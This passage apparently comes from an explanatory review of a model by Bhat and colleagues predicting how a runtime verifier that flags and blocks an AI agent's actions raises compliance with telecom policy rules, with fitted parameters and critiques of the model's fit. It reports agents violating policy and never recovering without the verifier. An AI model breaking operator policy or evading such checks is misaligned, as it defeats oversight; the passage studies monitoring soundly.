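- Without feedback, a compliant agent is at least as likely to stay compliant as one in violation is to recover.
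- A correct flag repairs a violation at least as often as the agent would alone.
- The verifier either makes no false blocks or makes only ones that do no more harm than leaving the agent alone (φ_safe ≥ 1 − δ).

They fitted the model to the two telecom rules on which interwhen had raised compliance from 62% to 100%. Without the verifier, δ was 0.45 and γ was 0, meaning that the agent never recovered by itself. With it, β, β′ and φ_fix were all 1, meaning that the verifier caught every violation, made no false blocks and always got the agent to correct itself. The model correctly predicts an improvement, but almost any useful verifier would help such an agent.

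The fitted model also predicts compliance rates far from the measured ones, with long-run values of 0% without the verifier and 69% with it. Bhat and colleagues point out that real conversations are too short for the long-run values to apply. But with these parameters the model never predicts more than about 75% after the first step, so short conversations can't explain the measured 100%. The measured rate probably describes traces after the agent has corrected its mistakes, whereas the model counts each violation before the correction.

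Bhat and colleagues say that two rules are not a comprehensive validation. The model also gives every step the same risk, although some telecom tasks are much harder for agents than others. Because the verifier made no false blocks on these rules, the fit provides no estimate of φ_safe, which has a large effect in the two worked cases. A team could measure φ_safe in a simulation by deliberately blocking valid calls and counting how often the agent still follows the policy afterwards.
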